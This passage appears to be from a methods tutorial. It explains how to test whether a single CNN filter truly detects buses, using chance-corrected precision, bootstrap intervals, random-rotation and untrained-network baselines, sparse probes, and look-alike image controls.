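Researchers studying real neurons use similar controls. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) tested whether images with similar captions produced similar responses in monkey visual cortex. It used one set of images to group the neurons and another to evaluate the match. In area V1, the correlation was 0.51, while 95% of 10,000 label shuffles gave correlations no higher than 0.02.

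### Reporting the score

An AP of 0.58 means little without the prevalence p, which is also the AP of a random ranking, as *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) derives. The chance-corrected score is

(AP − p) / (1 − p),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Filter 87 scores (0.58 − 0.02)/0.98 = 0.57. A person filter with the same AP would score only 0.33 at the prevalence of people in PASCAL VOC.

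The correction makes only the two ends of the scale comparable, and between them the score still depends on prevalence. The imaginary filter with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 has a precision of 0.25 in a collection with 2% buses but 0.94 in one with 50%. If we correct these precisions in the same way, they become 0.23 and 0.88, although the filter is the same.

Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, discuss an alternative called precision gain,

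(precision − p) / ((1 − p) · precision).

Substituting the formula for precision reduces this to 1 − f/r, where f is the false-positive rate and r is the recall. This expression does not include prevalence, so the filter scores 0.94 in both collections. But at a prevalence of 2%, three out of four detections by a filter with that score are false. Siblini et al. warn that the gain is hard to use for very rare classes because nearly every score is close to 1. The statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) includes the area under the curve of precision gain against recall gain. For a single filter, it is simplest to report AP, prevalence and the corrected score together.

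The score also needs an interval, which the researcher can compute with the bootstrap, as Yan and colleagues did when they tested labels. The researcher redraws the test photographs with replacement several thousand times, computes the AP for each redrawn set, and takes the middle 95% of the APs as the interval. The researcher should redraw whole photographs rather than individual buses, because buses in the same photograph are not independent and treating them separately would make the result look more certain than it is. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which measured how many planted errors AI reviewers find in scientific papers, gives the same reason for grouping errors by paper.

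For filter 87, the interval is 0.52 to 0.64, or 0.51 to 0.63 after the chance correction, so the filter only just meets the ranking standard. Such intervals can be too narrow. In simulations with a prevalence of 10%, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the ordinary bootstrap interval for the F1 score contained the true value less often than one computed after adding small artificial counts to the data.

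To test the threshold claim, the researcher fixes a threshold on the selection half. On the test half, 144 of the 240 buses and 104 of the 11,760 other objects exceed it. Recall is 0.60 and precision is 144/248, or 0.58, so filter 87 meets this standard too.

### Random directions and sparse probes

Filter 87 also has to do better than random mixtures of filters. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) argues that a single neuron carries little information of its own if rotating the layer makes no difference.

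Filter 87 is the best of 256, so a fair test compares it with the best of 256 random directions, chosen on the selection half and scored on the test half. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the same principle to classifiers, arguing that the best of t classifiers should be compared with the expected best of t random ones, not the average random one. In the example, the researcher rotates the 256 pooled responses at random 100 times. The best direction from each rotation has an AP of 0.14 on average on the test half, far below filter 87's 0.58.

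The number of candidates searched can strongly affect the result. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions in which some components were random or stayed close to their random starting values. On sparse probing in language models, the restricted versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The scores may be close partly because these autoencoders had at least 73,728 features, and a search through that many directions can find a good one even if training has hardly shaped them.

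The researcher next finds out how many filters the layer needs to detect buses. She trains sparse probes on the best k filters and then on the best k rotated directions, selecting each set with a search that handles duplicates better than ranking by weight does. The table shows the probes' AP on the test half.

| k | Single filters | Rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
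| 4 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 256 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two columns must agree at k = 256, because rotation doesn't affect an L2-regularized linear classifier on the whole layer. A mismatch would mean an error in the experiment. The top rows of the table are the informative ones. A second filter adds 0.18, and the next two add only 0.04. Two filters do much better than 16 rotated directions, so the information about buses is concentrated in a few filters.

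The researcher can also rotate the layer's axes gradually. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) did this when comparing separately trained networks, and found that the networks' single-unit axes agreed more than chance would predict. For filter 87, if the best AP falls steadily as the axes turn away from the filters, that would be further evidence that the filter axes matter.

### An untrained network

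A filter could also separate buses from other objects without having learned anything, because of the network's design and the choice of pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study that placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. In standard analyses, regions of the salmon's brain appeared to predict social emotions. The paper warns that methods for interpreting networks, including probes, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

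This can happen in AlexNet. Baek, Song and colleagues (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021) gave the network random weights and looked for face-selective units in conv-5. They counted each filter at each position as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264. On average, 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures. They did not correct for the number of units, but at their threshold of 0.001, chance alone would produce only about 43. The selected units also responded more to new faces, which had not been used to select them, than to other pictures.

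These were not face filters in the sense claimed for filter 87. Baek and colleagues found that the same filter could be selective for faces at one position and not at another, and they controlled the size and location of the objects in their pictures, so the units may have relied on where the parts of a face fell in the picture. Max pooling would discard that information. Selective units appeared for only 39 of 1,000 ImageNet classes, mostly ones with simple shapes. Still, the experiment shows that a significant preference for a class does not prove that the network learned that preference.

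A sound test would therefore repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best filter, on untrained copies of the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized a language model in several ways, including restoring its original starting weights and drawing new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. By several measures, the model with newly drawn weights was more similar to the trained model, so it is the stricter control.

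In ten untrained copies of the bus network, the best filter has an average AP of 0.06. The researcher should compare this directly with the trained filter's 0.58, without first dividing each score by that of a probe on the whole layer. Probes on untrained networks usually have much lower accuracy, which *SAEBench* (2025) warns can make relative comparisons misleading. If an untrained filter had reached 0.58, it would still have separated buses from other objects, but the researcher could not have attributed the result to training.

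### Trucks and empty bus stops

PASCAL VOC has no truck class, so a filter for any large vehicle with a flat front could get a high AP for buses. A filter with a high AP could also be responding to something outside the bus. Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that supposedly represents a cloudy lung but responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If those markings mostly appear on images of sick patients, the neuron will score well for the disease.

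To test for both problems, the researcher collects pictures of bus look-alikes and of typical bus backgrounds without a bus, and alters pictures of buses. Baek and colleagues used a control of this kind when they cut faces into small patches and rearranged them. Their face units responded no more to the scrambled faces than to other objects, so local details such as eyes were not enough to activate them. The table shows how often filter 87 exceeds its threshold.

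| Pictures | Share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Buses from the front | 85% |
| Buses from the side | 35% |
| Objects of the other 19 classes | 0.9% |
| Trucks, vans and trams from the front | 12% |
| Bus stops and streets without a bus | 1% |
| Fronts of buses, pasted onto unrelated backgrounds | 81% |
| Fronts of buses, cut into patches and rearranged | 4% |

The filter hardly responds to bus stops and streets, and it still responds to buses when the usual background is missing, so the background does not cause its response. Look-alikes are a more serious problem. On a road with ten trucks, vans or trams for every bus, all seen from the front, the filter would correctly detect 85 of every 100 buses but also wrongly flag 120 other vehicles, giving it a precision of only 0.41.

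A similar control works when people judge a filter by the pictures that activate it most. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of units in vision models, replaced those pictures with ones that carried little or no information about the unit. If the test measured only how well people understood the unit, their accuracy should then fall to 50%, the rate for guessing.

### Four patterns of results

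No single comparison can identify how the layer represents buses, but the four main possibilities predict different combinations of results.

| Test | Grandmother cell | A few subtype filters | Distributed code | Accompanying cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP of the best filter on new pictures | Close to 1 | Moderate for buses, high for one kind of bus | Low | Can be high |
| Best filter against the best random direction | Far better | Far better | Similar or somewhat better | Often better |
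| AP of sparse probes as k grows | High from k = 1 | Levels off after a few filters | Rises slowly | Can follow any of these patterns |
| Look-alikes | No response | Little response | Single filters often respond | Response if the cue is present |
| Backgrounds without a bus | No response | No response | No consistent pattern | Response |
| Buses on unrelated backgrounds | Response to all | Response to one kind | No consistent pattern | Little response |

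A distributed code can take two forms. If the probes improve as slowly with single filters as with rotated directions, the filter axes have no special role in representing buses. If the probes do better with single filters than with rotated directions but still need dozens of filters, the axes matter even though no small group of filters is enough to represent buses.

A grandmother cell is the hardest of the four to establish. Even if a filter raised no false alarms among 11,760 objects, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 0.025%. If only one object in 10,000 is a bus, that rate would produce about 2.5 false alarms for each bus.

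Filter 87 best fits the second column. It meets the standards for ranking and threshold, but it misses most side views, and adding one more filter recovers much of the performance. To test the causal claim, the researcher silences each filter in turn. Silencing filter 87 lowers the network's recognition rate for buses by 12 percentage points, while silencing any other filter lowers it by no more than 7. Filter 87 therefore meets all three standards for "detects buses", although "responds to the fronts of buses and, less often, of similar vehicles" describes it better.

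The researcher planned the comparison of front and side views in advance but drew the new description from the test results. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against using the same data to define a subgroup and to test it. The researcher therefore needs a third set of photographs to test the claim that filter 87 detects the fronts of buses.
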